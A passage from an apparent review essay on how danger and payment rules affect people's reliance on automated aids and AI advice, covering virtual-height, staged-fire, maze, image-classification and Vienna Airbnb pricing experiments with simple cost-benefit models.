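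Their next experiment tested how height affected reliance. Participants played a technician on another planet where "information clouds" travelled up and down tall transparent masts and sometimes froze. A capsule took them to a frozen cloud, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. They extended a ramp from the capsule, crossed it by physically walking through the laboratory while wearing a headset, and reset the cloud by hand.

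Before stepping out of the capsule, participants had to work out whether the atmosphere would damage the ramp. There were seven possible atmospheric conditions, six of them harmful. Participants could open readings for electricity, temperature, radiation and acidity to diagnose the condition, and then had to mix the right protective coating. If they went out with the wrong coating, the ramp began to crack. Participants who did not return to the capsule in time fell for 1.5 seconds before the scene turned white, so that nobody experienced hitting the ground. Throughout the task, they also had to press a trigger whenever a voice called their number.

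Each participant used one of two automated aids. The simpler one, which 31 people used, reported whether something was wrong and whether the problem was chemical or energetic. This narrowed six harmful conditions to three, so participants still had to open at least two readings to identify the condition. The other 34 had an aid that named the condition and the ingredients for the coating. They could follow it without opening any readings, although the experimenters had asked them to check it for their own safety. Both aids were right every time, but the experimenters told participants only that their aid was very reliable.

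Each person completed eight blocks of four trials, alternating between the two heights, and half began at each height. Hoesterey and Onnasch expected the usual laboratory result near the ground, with people checking less if the aid gave them a complete answer. At 70 metres, they expected this difference to disappear because participants would not want to risk a fall. They predicted that trust would be the same at both heights, and that both trust and reliance would grow over the session.

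As intended, participants rated walking over the ramp as clearly riskier at 70 metres, although the difference shrank as they got used to it. Their reported trust in the aid did not depend on the height. People with the more complete aid trusted it less at first than the others trusted theirs, but by the end both groups reported similarly high trust.

Height affected checking mainly among people with the more complete aid. They opened fewer of the necessary readings near the ground than at 70 metres, and they opened fewer as the session went on, especially near the ground. People with the simpler aid checked equally often at both heights, as expected, since their task required it. Decision times followed a similar pattern, but the difference between the two groups in the effect of height just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

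People with the more complete aid still opened fewer readings than the others at 70 metres, contrary to the prediction that the groups would check equally. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 near the ground. The prospect of a virtual fall therefore made them more careful but did not stop them from taking shortcuts. Hoesterey and Onnasch conclude that experiments without risk may exaggerate how much a more complete aid reduces checking, though such experiments probably get the direction of the effect right.

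This is better evidence about danger than the driving experiment because the same people worked at both heights, in a balanced order. The aid was equally reliable at 70 metres and half a metre, so a change in its reliability cannot explain why they checked more when they were higher up.

Because the aid never made a mistake, the experiment could not measure overreliance. Participants who skipped the readings saved time and lost nothing. The extra checks at 70 metres might not have caught a wrong diagnosis, since some pilots and laboratory participants have looked at contradictory information and followed the aid anyway.

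Hoesterey and Onnasch also excluded some of the participants most relevant to the question. They analysed data from 65 of the 82 people who came. Most exclusions had ordinary reasons, such as a faulty headset or difficulty with the task, and one person withdrew after experiencing the height for the first time. But the researchers excluded three others because they had never opened a reading to verify the aid, treating them as outliers who had ignored the instructions. These three were also the most reliant participants in the experiment, and apparently did not check the aid even at a virtual height of 70 metres.

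A later dissertation by Hösterey, the same researcher under the German spelling of his name, reports a third experiment in the same virtual setting. It tested whether trust explained the effect of an aid's reliability on what people did. Trust explained this effect only when it was measured with a single question, and only under risk. This further supports the idea that trust guides behaviour more when people have something to lose. But because other trust measures did not explain the effect even under risk, Hösterey warns against using them as a substitute for observing behaviour.

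### A staged fire

Participants in virtual reality know they can take off the headset. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) instead staged an emergency in a real building without telling participants what the experiment was about. Georgia Tech gives the details in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, and had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead them to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The volunteers then filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off a smoke alarm.

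When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in, marked with exit signs, was in a different direction. Robinette expected that people who had seen the robot fail would ignore it, but all of them followed it. Participants began to question its directions only when it made obvious errors during the alarm, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

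The researchers suggest that people under time pressure may have treated the robot as an authority. They note that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. This contrast suggests that danger can increase reliance, but the simulations differed from the staged fire in other ways too, since a robot on a screen is easier to ignore than one standing in the corridor. To isolate the effect of danger, the researchers would have needed to run the same test in the same building without smoke, perhaps by having the robot show people out after the survey.

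The volunteers may also have had sensible reasons to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway through which they had entered, so another exit might have seemed safer, and they might plausibly have thought that a robot built for evacuations had information about the fire's location. Heading for the blocked room, as some volunteers did, is harder to justify.

The volunteers may not have believed in the fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. The volunteers may have realised they were not in danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the study. A frightened person and someone who only wanted to finish the study would both follow the robot, so researchers cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. A questionnaire afterwards can help,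 but people who were fooled by a false alarm may be reluctant to admit it.

### Why danger can reduce or increase reliance

Participants relied less on the aid when the danger was greater in Perkins's route-planning task, in the driving simulator and, among those with the more complete aid, at virtual heights. The convoy and fire experiments suggest that people rely more on an aid when the danger is greater, though both results have other possible explanations. The findings probably differ partly because participants had different ways of responding to the danger.

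People can respond to danger by checking an aid only if they have something to check it against. At 70 metres, the readings were a few clicks away and nobody was hurrying the participants, so an extra look was a small inconvenience compared with a fall. Holbrook's participants could not look at the marked image again. However much they dreaded killing a child, they could only choose between their own doubtful memory and the robot's opinion. In a fire, people could explore the building before choosing an exit, but taking that time is dangerous. An emergency therefore makes checking both more valuable and riskier, and people may reasonably rely on whatever guidance is in front of them.

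Danger may also push people towards the safest action, whatever the aid recommends. In an automated car, the cautious response is usually to watch the road and take over, which researchers count as less reliance. In the drone task, withdrawing protects civilians whether or not the robot recommends it. A participant who always withdrew when in doubt would seem to rely on the robot when its label was "civilian" and to distrust it when the label was "enemy". A study that reports only how often people agreed with the aid could therefore find that danger increased or reduced reliance, depending on what the aid usually recommended.

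It also matters whether the danger comes from the surroundings or from the aid. Stuck and Tomlinson distinguish situational risk from relational risk, which comes from depending on a particular partner. A greater height raises situational risk without making the aid less reliable. A car that swerves or an adviser who recommends the route with the most past attacks raises both. People should rely less on an aid that has begun to fail, even if the consequences are minor. When only the surroundings become more dangerous, they might rely more on an aid they consider better than themselves, as a nervous driver might in thick fog.

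An experimenter could test these explanations by varying the danger and the quality of the aid separately, and by letting only some participants check the advice. In the virtual-height experiment, a third group could receive the complete diagnosis but have no access to the readings, and the aid could be wrong on a few trials at each height. If danger affects reliance mainly by making people check the advice, participants with access to the readings should catch more of the errors when they are higher up, while height should make little difference to participants without access.

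## How a payment rule changes the choice to follow or check an aid

An experimenter who pays for correct answers knows exactly what a mistake costs, whereas nobody knows how much a virtual fall of 70 metres matters to each participant. The experimenter can therefore calculate what someone who cared only about earnings and effort would do, and compare this with how people behave. The model below illustrates this calculation with invented numbers.

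### When checking pays

Suppose a participant earns a bonus B for a correct answer and loses a penalty L for a wrong one. The aid is right with probability a. A participant who checks its advice against the raw information is right with probability v, but checking costs c, the value they place on the time and effort. Accepting the advice unread earns them aB − (1 − a)L on average, and checking earns them vB − (1 − v)L − c. Checking is the better choice when

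(v − a)(B + L) > c

The left side is the gain in accuracy multiplied by the difference in pay between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose the aid is right 80% of the time (a = 0.80), checking raises accuracy to 90% (v = 0.90), and checking takes 15 seconds, which are worth $0.05 (c) to someone who values their time at $12 an hour. Checking is then worthwhile only if B + L exceeds $0.05 / 0.10 = $0.50.

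Some studies pay far less than that. With the 5-cent bonus and 2-cent penalty mentioned earlier, B + L is 7 cents, so checking a recommendation would earn 0.7 cents for five cents' worth of effort. A participant who cared only about pay and effort would accept every recommendation without checking it, including the wrong ones.

The threshold is much higher for a very accurate aid. If the aid is right 99% of the time and checking raises accuracy to 99.5%, checking is worth the same effort only when B + L exceeds $10, which is more than a laboratory is likely to offer for a single answer.

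### When following pays

Some people would rather trust their own judgement than defer to a machine, even at some cost. Suppose a participant has already formed an answer, which is right with probability h. They dislike giving it up, and d is the amount of money that would just make up for this. Following the aid is better than keeping their own answer when

(a − h)(B + L) > d

With a = 0.80, h = 0.60 and d = $0.04, the threshold is $0.04 / 0.20 = $0.20. Below it, the participant keeps their own answer even though the aid is right more often. Higher stakes make people rely on the aid more in this choice, but less when they choose between checking the aid's answer and accepting it unread.

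The same person can respond in both ways. Suppose they dislike using the aid's advice just as much after checking it as without checking it, and there is no penalty for a wrong answer. The table gives the average value of each choice in cents, after subtracting effort and dislike.

| Bonus for a correct answer | Keep own answer | Accept advice unread | Check advice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
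| 10 cents | 6 | 4 | 0 | Keep own answer |
| 30 cents | 18 | 20 | 18 | Accept advice unread |
| 80 cents | 48 | 60 | 63 | Check advice |

An experimenter who compared bonuses of 10 and 30 cents would conclude that larger bonuses increase reliance, while one who compared 30 and 80 cents would conclude that they make people more careful. Both would be right about the range they tested, so contradictory findings about payment don't necessarily mean that one of the experiments was flawed.

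Participants act on their beliefs about how accurate they and the aid are, and these beliefs may be wrong. Skitka's students, for example, thought their aid was right less often than it was. If the participant in the example believes they are right 85% of the time when the true figure is 60%, they will expect a loss from following the aid at any level of pay, and a larger loss when the bonus is larger. Higher stakes give people a stronger reason to act on their beliefs, but correct those beliefs only if they also lead people to look for evidence, such as feedback on earlier answers.

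Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, similarly modeled a person who can either accept an AI system's answer or solve the problem alone. They wanted to train AI systems to be most useful when people would accept their advice. In one of their examples, the person never makes a mistake alone, but solving a problem takes effort worth half the reward for a correct answer, and a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns. This person should accept any answer that the system is at least 75% sure of.

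Bansal and colleagues assumed that the person always makes the most profitable choice, correctly trusts the system's stated confidence and is equally accurate on every case. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because a radiologist may find some scans easy to read and others very hard, and will usually have some idea which ones are hard.

### Mazes at one cent and at 50 cents

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people rely too much on AI partly because checking it is not worth the effort. In five studies with 731 participants in total, people had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze. When the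 suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The first three studies paid a flat $4 for about 20 minutes and varied how hard it was to check the suggested exit from a maze. Participants who saw only the suggested exit followed more wrong suggestions in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Showing the path to the exit made no clear difference at these two sizes, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50, where solving the maze unaided took the most effort. A path drawn on the maze led to less overreliance than a written list of directions such as "left, up, right".

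In a small exploratory comparison, 15 people saw the part of the path beyond the wall highlighted in blue. On average they followed none of the wrong suggestions, although they earned nothing extra for being right. The simple model predicts that people on flat pay will never check, but some evidently want to be right anyway, at least when a mistake is easy to see. A few participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

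The fourth study tested payment directly. Its 114 participants worked on the largest mazes and earned $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. Because the AI was right about 80% of the time, perfect checking could add only about 20 percentage points of accuracy, worth 0.2 cents per maze at the low rate and 10 cents at the high rate.

Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was one cent. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), measured on the statistical model's scale rather than in percentage points. If that scale is log-odds, as the size of some other estimates suggests, someone who followed half of the wrong suggestions for one cent would follow about 28% of them for 50 cents. Showing the path, which made mistakes easier to find, had a larger estimated effect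 in the same study (2.47), so it seems to have helped more than the higher bonus.

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave every participant both rates because people judge a sum of money against a reference point. This makes an effect easier to detect, but some of the difference may come from people losing interest when the bonus fell to a cent. A group that earned a cent throughout might have tried harder. Each participant also saw only about four wrong suggestions. The analysis covered only those, so it doesn't show whether the larger bonus also made people reject good advice.

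A fifth study, with 76 participants, measured how much pay people would give up to save effort. They repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer changed after each choice until they had almost no preference between the two. They gave up about 19 credits more for a path drawn on the maze than for written directions. At the study's exchange rate, the drawn path was worth about 2 cents more per maze, which is a rough measure of the effort it saved. Someone who values effort this way should respond to differences of a few cents, as the model assumes.

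The cost-benefit account is hard to refute unless researchers measure effort independently like this, because a supporter could explain almost any failed experiment by saying that the task took more or less effort than intended. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two similar experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because there did not appear to be a large effect, and they do not report the results. They suggest that the longer passages were too easy to skim, which fits some participants' descriptions of what they did.

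### What each payment rule rewards

Participants who are paid a flat amount earn more per hour by finishing sooner. Someone who finishes a 20-minute study in ten minutes doubles their hourly rate, and the quickest way to finish is to accept whatever the aid recommends. Of the 88 papers in the review by Kaur and colleagues that described their payments, 41 mentioned a base payment and no bonus. Researchers can use attention questions to exclude careless participants, but someone may read those questions closely and still accept all the aid's advice without reading it.

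When participants are paid for each correct answer, they earn the same amount whether the answer is their own or the aid's. Suppose there are 30 trials at 5 cents each, with the aid and the cost of checking from the earlier example. Someone who accepts everything earns $1.20 on average. Someone who checks everything earns $1.35, but the extra 15 cents takes effort worth $1.50. The bonus gives participants a reason to prefer the aid to their own less accurate guesses, but hardly any reason to look for its mistakes.

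The amount stated in the instructions can also make a bonus look larger than it is. One study that Kaur and colleagues quote picked a single prediction at random and paid $1 if it was correct. In a session of 30 trials, such a bonus is worth an average of about 3 cents per correct prediction, though the prospect of a whole dollar may motivate people more than that. Another study paid $5 to anyone whose accuracy exceeded 65%. If an aid is right on 16 of 20 trials, everyone who copies it passes that threshold, and a bonus of any size gives them no reason to do better.

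In the model, only the sum of the bonus for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one matters, so a 50-cent bonus is equivalent to a 25-cent bonus with a 25-cent penalty. Real people may respond more to the penalty because, as Kaur and colleagues note, prospect theory holds that losses affect people more than gains. Participants can avoid a penalty by dropping out or, if the experiment allows it, by leaving hard questions blank. Those who remain may then be unusually confident. If the rules prevent earnings from falling below zero, anyone who has already lost their bonus can guess without losing more money.

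In a tournament, a participant's pay depends on beating other people. Kaur and colleagues cite a study that paid relatively large bonuses to the two annotators who made the most virtual money. Such a prize can encourage people to reject advice they believe is right. Suppose ten people compete for one prize, with ties broken by a random draw, and nine of them copy every answer from the same aid. If the tenth does the same, all ten tie and each has a 10% chance of winning. If the tenth instead overrides the aid on one two-choice question where the aid has a 70% chance of being right, their expected score falls by 0.4 of an answer, but their chance of winning rises to 30%. Real participants may not reason this way, and the next section describes what happened when experimenters held a tournament.

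A scoring rule can reward participants for stating honestly how sure they are. Under the Brier rule, which one of the studies in the review used, the participant states a probability p that something is true and loses an amount proportional to the squared error. That is (1 − p)² if it is true and p² if it is false. If the participant's real belief is q, they expect to lose

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

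This is smallest when p = q, so exaggerating or hiding doubt lowers their expected payment.

The rule rewards participants for stating their true confidence, but it gives them only a weak incentive to check the aid. Suppose a perfect forecast pays 10 cents and a completely wrong one pays nothing. A participant who always says 50% earns 7.5 cents per trial without looking at anything. One who copies an aid that is 80% accurate, and always states 80% confidence, earns 8.4 cents on average. If checking the advice raises accuracy to 90%, and the participant states 90% confidence, the average rises to 9.1 cents. Checking therefore adds 0.7 cents per trial, compared with 1 cent if each correct answer simply paid 10 cents.

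A scoring rule also works only if participants understand that honest answers earn them the most money on average. The researchers who used the Brier score explained this in a tutorial and tested participants on it. Only five of the 97 papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed discussed how the researchers had told participants about the payment rule.

Researchers could instead pay directly for good use of the aid. Kaur and colleagues consider a larger bonus for correct answers when the AI is wrong, or for correct final answers after an initial disagreement with it. They point out that this would encourage the behaviour researchers want to measure. The second rule is also easy to exploit, because a participant could deliberately give a bad first answer to disagree with the aid and then switch.

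### A bonus for answering independently

*When Thinking Pays Off*, first released in November 2025, argues that common payment schemes encourage overreliance even among people who know exactly how accurate they and the AI are. Its argument builds on Bansal and colleagues' model. A person can follow the AI, which is right with probability P_AI, or solve the problem independently, in which case they are right with probability P_H. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving takes effort worth λ. The person does best to follow the AI when

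P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

The last term makes following the AI more worthwhile whenever solving takes effort. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong answer has no penalty, and solving takes 2 pence worth of effort. Someone who would be right 90% of the time alone should then follow any advice with at least a 57% chance of being right. The gap between these two percentages shrinks as the stakes rise, but never disappears while solving takes effort.

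The paper calls this a misalignment of incentives, but that depends on what accuracy is worth to the person paying for it. If a correct answer is worth only 6 pence to everyone involved, saving effort worth 2 pence may be a sensible choice. The criticism is more convincing when a correct diagnosis is worth far more to a hospital than its doctors' pay reflects.

As a remedy, the researchers propose an extra bonus θ for solving a problem independently and getting it right. The rule for following the AI then becomes

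P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ) / (γ + β)

If θ = λ / P_H, the last term is zero and the person does best to follow either their own judgement or the AI's advice, whichever is more likely to be right. A larger bonus gives people a reason to reject advice that is more likely to be right than they are. With γ = 3 pence, no penalty, θ = 6 pence and λ = 2 pence, someone who is right half the time should reject the AI's advice unless it is at least 83% likely to be right. Choosing the right bonus requires knowing people's effort and accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that both are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks.

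They tested the idea on 180 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform, with 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. People were likely to do better than the AI on ten of the images, worse on ten, and about equally well on the rest. For each image, participants saw the AI's suggestion and one of four confidence levels, from very low to very high. They could accept the suggestion or open a grid of all 16 categories and choose for themselves, at which point the suggestion disappeared.

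Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. The baseline group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A "static bonus" group earned 3 pence for each correct answer and another 3 pence if they had solved it themselves. A "dynamic bonus" group also earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 6 pence for solving it themselves on the 15 images where the AI had low confidence. They received no bonus on the other 15.

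| Result | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Followed the AI where it was likely to do better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Followed the AI where people were likely to do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people were likely to do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
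| Average number of images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people follow the AI much less often. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers' averages gave more weight to participants whose rates they considered more precise, and this gave extra weight to people who almost always or almost never followed the AI. The weighting probably explains why the static group's overall rate of 13.0% is lower than its rate for any of the three kinds of image. But the fall is too large for the weighting to have caused it, and it appeared for all three kinds.

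The dynamic group followed the AI on 10.1% of images with a bonus and 45.2% of images without one. The bonus cannot account for the whole gap, because it appeared only when the AI reported low confidence, which is itself a good reason to ignore advice. The bonuses also reduced reliance where the AI was likely to be better, so they did not simply make people better at judging when to follow it.

The evidence that the dynamic bonus improved accuracy is weak. The overall gain over the baseline was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference of this size would ordinarily give a t statistic of about 0.5, which chance could easily produce. The paper reports 5.04 and a p-value below 0.001, apparently because the weighting treated the sample as much larger than it was. The gain of about seven points on images where people were likely to do better is more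 promising, but an ordinary test would give a t statistic of only about 1.4.

The researchers also argue that the dynamic bonus improved accuracy by directing effort to the right images, because accuracy rose significantly on images with a bonus but not on the others. But the gains over the baseline were almost the same, at 1.3 and 1.0 percentage points respectively, so they are poor evidence that the bonus raised accuracy only where participants could earn it.

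The paper's warning about badly designed incentives comes mainly from the static group, where accepting a correct suggestion earned 3 pence but opening the grid and choosing the same category earned 6 pence. Participants only had to remember one word to collect the extra money. The rate of choosing to solve and then giving the AI's answer was 45.4% in this group, compared with 17.3% in the baseline group. Some of these answers must have been honest agreement, since the baseline group had nothing to gain by copying and people who solve more images will agree with the AI more often. But one participant wrote that they would tend to solve the task themselves for the bonus even if the AI was correct. Copying may also explain why the static group did slightly better than the baseline group on images that favoured the AI, even though it accepted the AI's suggestions far less often.

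The static bonus was probably too generous as well. The researchers chose 3 pence so that always solving would earn as much as always following, assuming that an image takes 20 seconds to solve. A person would then finish 15 images in five minutes and get half of them right, earning an expected 45 pence. The static group completed almost 27 images on average while solving most of them. At that pace, someone with 50% accuracy would earn about 81 pence, compared with 45 pence for following the AI on all 30 images. Participants therefore had a good financial reason to ignore the AI's advice or pretend to ignore it.

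The dynamic bonus also had drawbacks. Participants in that group reported a higher mental workload than the baseline group and completed the fewest images. Multiplying the average number of images by the average accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person in the dynamic group, 16.3 in the baseline group and 17.0 in the static group, which reverses the ranking by accuracy. An employer who needed as many correct labels as possible in five minutes might prefer the static bonus, despite the gaming, while one for whom each wrong label was expensive might prefer the dynamic bonus.

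## Evidence that payment by results increases reliance

In the cost-benefit model, a larger bonus can make people rely on an aid more or less. Two early experiments found that financial incentives made people rely less on help they should have used. *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) examined when people follow a rule in a task where the evidence makes one answer more likely but never certain. *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings* (Ashton, 1990) studied financial incentives, performance feedback and pressure to justify one's answers in accounting.

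In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues call the result of both experiments paradoxical. Financial incentives undermined the benefit people could have gained from using an algorithm, seemingly by encouraging them to put unproductive effort into the task instead of relying on the algorithm.

### How trying harder can lower a score

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a rule picks the right one of two answers in 70% of cases, and nothing else in the evidence shows which 30% it will get wrong. A bored participant who applies the rule every time scores 70%. A keen participant notices that the rule misses three bonuses in ten, and overrides it on 30% of the cases in the hope of winning some of them. But they can't tell where the rule fails, so they are right on 70% of the cases where they follow it and on 30% of those where they don't. Their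 overall accuracy is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58%. The keen participant cares more about being right but does 12 percentage points worse. If a bonus turns bored participants into keen ones, it will reduce both reliance and accuracy.

Payment often fails to improve performance in other kinds of experiment too. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that paid nothing, a little or a lot for good performance. Most commonly, payment had no effect on average performance, though higher payment usually made results less variable. Payment did often help in judgement tasks where more effort leads to better answers, unlike the example above, where more effort leads to worse ones.

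Bonner and Sprinkle (2002), in *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance*, write that money improves performance only if it increases effort and the effort improves the result. People may put that effort into the current task, by working longer or concentrating harder, or into developing a new strategy, which is likely to hurt their performance at first and help it later. Someone who tries to find a better formula than the rule is developing a strategy, and in a short experiment with a good rule, the benefit may never come.

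### Guessing the price of a flat in Vienna

In an experiment published in *Management Science* in January 2026, Greiner and colleagues found that payment by results made people rely more on an algorithm. The 1,489 participants each estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb flats in Vienna. For each flat, they saw a photo, a description, the average review scores and a map.

The experiment combined three payment schemes with three advice conditions, making nine groups of 142 to 186 people. Some participants received a fixed payment, some earned more for better estimates of their own, and some competed in a tournament. Under each scheme, one group worked alone, another received estimates from an AI algorithm, and a third received estimates from an algorithm whose description also mentioned human expertise. Participants who received advice gave one estimate before they saw the algorithm's and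 another afterwards.

The algorithm was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers built and tested it on 5,426 real Viennese listings, the number left after they removed those with few reviews or unusual prices. It used facts such as the district, the number of beds, the average rating and whether the host had Airbnb's "superhost" status. It did not use the photo or the written description, so participants had some information that the algorithm lacked.

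This extra information didn't help them much. The researchers used a regression to find the combination of a participant's first estimate and the algorithm's estimate that best predicted the real price. For participants with plain AI advice, the coefficients were about 0.05 on their own estimate and 0.85 on the algorithm's, so the algorithm's estimate had about 94% of the combined weight. This figure is for the average participant and the flats in this experiment, and the estimates of someone who knew the Viennese market well might have deserved more weight. But for most participants, relying more on the algorithm was a good idea.

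### More reliance under both payment schemes

Greiner and colleagues estimated how much each scheme raised the weight of advice compared with fixed payment. For the version with human expertise, the figures below add the effect of payment under plain AI advice to the estimated difference between the two kinds of advice.

| Increase in weight of advice over fixed payment | First flat | Flats 2–5 | Flats 6–10 |
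|---|---|---|---|
| Performance pay, plain AI advice | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tournament, plain AI advice | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Performance pay, advice with human expertise | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tournament, advice with human expertise | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With plain AI advice, all the increases are statistically significant except the one for the tournament on the first flat. The increases are modest in practice. If a participant first guesses €60 and the algorithm recommends €100, an extra weight of 0.14 on the advice moves the final estimate €5.60 closer to it, and an extra weight of 0.09 moves it €3.60 closer.

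A tournament can reward people for departing from advice that their rivals copy, but this incentive is weaker in a pricing task. Participants start from different estimates and usually move only part of the way towards the advice, so their answers rarely match even if everyone relies on the algorithm more. The tournament's smaller effect on reliance for the first flat might still reflect a wish to stand out, but the gap between the two schemes narrowed over the session.

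Describing the advice as partly human also increased reliance, but mainly among people on fixed pay. The description said that the algorithm incorporated the advice of five people with substantial experience of pricing Airbnb flats. Under fixed pay, it raised the weight of advice by 0.09 on the first flat and by about 0.04 to 0.05 afterwards, although the increase for flats 2 to 5 was not significant. Under performance pay, it made almost no difference. Perhaps performance pay and a reassuring description increase reliance among the same hesitant people, so the description adds little when performance pay has already had this effect.

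This explanation depends on how the researchers treated unusual answers. Their main analysis limits the weight of advice to values between 0 and 1. When they removed these limits in a second analysis, performance pay raised reliance on plain AI advice by 0.11 and on advice with human expertise by 0.10, averaged over all ten flats. The tournament also raised reliance on plain AI advice by 0.11.

The uncapped figures are noisier, but they still show that payment increased reliance. They also give much less reason to believe that performance pay increases reliance only among people who have not heard about the human experts, or that a tournament increases it less than performance pay does.

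### Reliance without a clear change in credibility

After the last flat, participants answered questions about how they had used the algorithm. With plain AI advice, those on performance pay or in the tournament rated their use of the algorithm about eight points higher than the fixed-pay group, whose average was roughly 47. Performance pay had no significant effect on ratings of the algorithm's credibility, and the tournament raised them by 0.4 points, an effect that was only marginally significant.

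Payment therefore seems to have changed how people used the advice more than what they thought of it. This fits the cost-benefit model, and means a questionnaire about credibility could easily have missed the effect.

The description with human expertise likewise increased reliance under fixed pay without significantly increasing rated credibility. Greiner and colleagues ran a follow-up survey to find out whether it mattered how the experts and the algorithm worked together. Each of the 1,516 respondents read either the original description or one of five versions with an added detail, such as that the experts adjusted the algorithm's prediction or that the final estimate gave the algorithm 80% of the weight. Average rated credibility was between 6.1 and 6.2 out of 10 for all six descriptions.

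The researchers conclude that their findings probably apply to many ways of combining human and machine expertise. The survey supports this only in part. It had no purely automated algorithm for comparison, and it measured what people said about imaginary advice. In the main experiment, what people said about advice predicted poorly how much they used real advice. Many respondents also missed the detail that set their description apart. Of the 1,257 who read an extended version, only 708 could later identify it correctly, although the results were similar among those who could.

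### Where the extra effort went

Payment also made people work longer. Across all participants, including those without advice, performance pay added about 15 seconds on the first flat, five seconds per flat on the next four and three seconds per flat on the last five. The tournament added about 13 seconds at first and four seconds per flat later.

Participants who received advice spent nearly all of this extra time on their first estimate, before they saw the algorithm's recommendation. With plain AI advice, performance pay added an average of 6.4 seconds to the first estimate and the tournament added 5.6. Each scheme added less than a second to the final estimate, too little to distinguish from zero. Closer examination of the advice evidently does not explain why people on performance-linked pay relied more on the algorithm.

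The extra thought did not clearly improve their first estimates either. Performance pay had no significant effect on the error of the first estimate among people with plain AI advice. It did significantly reduce the average error among those who had read about the human experts, by about 2.8 currency units compared with fixed pay. For most people, though, the extra effort was as unproductive as in the older studies, but here it did not replace reliance on the algorithm.

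Perhaps people who think harder about a price realise how little they know. A participant who glances at a photo and types 80 may be content with that number, while someone who spends another 15 seconds comparing the location with the number of beds may see that 60 or 120 would be just as plausible, and so have more reason to use the algorithm's estimate. Judging by their regressions, Greiner and colleagues did not ask participants how sure they were of each estimate, so this explanation remains a guess.

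People also made less effort when they knew they would receive advice, spending about six seconds less on their first estimate than those who worked alone. Payment roughly offset this loss of effort, but its effect did not differ significantly between people with and without advice.

### Why the final estimates hardly improved

Greiner and colleagues found that payment made participants use the algorithm's advice more, but for the most part they found no significant improvement in the accuracy of participants' final estimates. An improvement would be expected, because the advice was much better than the participants' own estimates.

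The advice reduced the average error by about 18 currency units per night on the first flat and 24 on later ones, compared with working alone. Performance pay changed the average error by about two units or less in each part of the session, and none of these changes was significant. The tournament significantly reduced the error on flats 2 to 5, by about four units on average. This gain came mainly from people without advice, whose error fell by about ten units. The error of people with plain AI advice hardly changed.

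Greiner and colleagues originally reported, in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, that financial incentives improved performance both with and without advice. The regressions in the published version do not support such a broad claim, because they show a significant gain for only one payment scheme, in one part of the session, and mostly where no algorithm was available.

One reason is that the increase in reliance was small. Among people who received advice, adopting it fully was associated with an error 3.3 units smaller than ignoring it. If that were the true effect of relying on the advice, giving it 0.09 more weight would reduce the error by only 0.3 units, which would be very hard to detect. But the figure probably understates the benefit. People whose first estimate is already close to the advice have little error to correct and little reason to change their estimate, so ignoring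 the advice looks less harmful than it is.

The final error depends on both the first estimate and the weight of advice, and people varied greatly in both. Greiner and colleagues also suspected that this variation may have hidden the effect of payment, and they tested the idea with three simulations.

The first simulation kept each person's real first estimate but gave everyone in a group that group's average weight of advice. Performance pay then reduced the error by about 1.5 units with plain AI advice, a significant improvement. The tournament's effect was not significant. The second simulation replaced each person's weight of advice with the one a regression predicted for them, and the results were almost the same.

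The third simulation did the reverse, keeping each person's real weight of advice but giving everyone in a group the same first estimate for each flat, the group's average. With plain AI advice, performance pay reduced the error significantly but only by about 0.3 units, and the tournament had no significant effect. With the advice that included human expertise, only the tournament reduced the error significantly.

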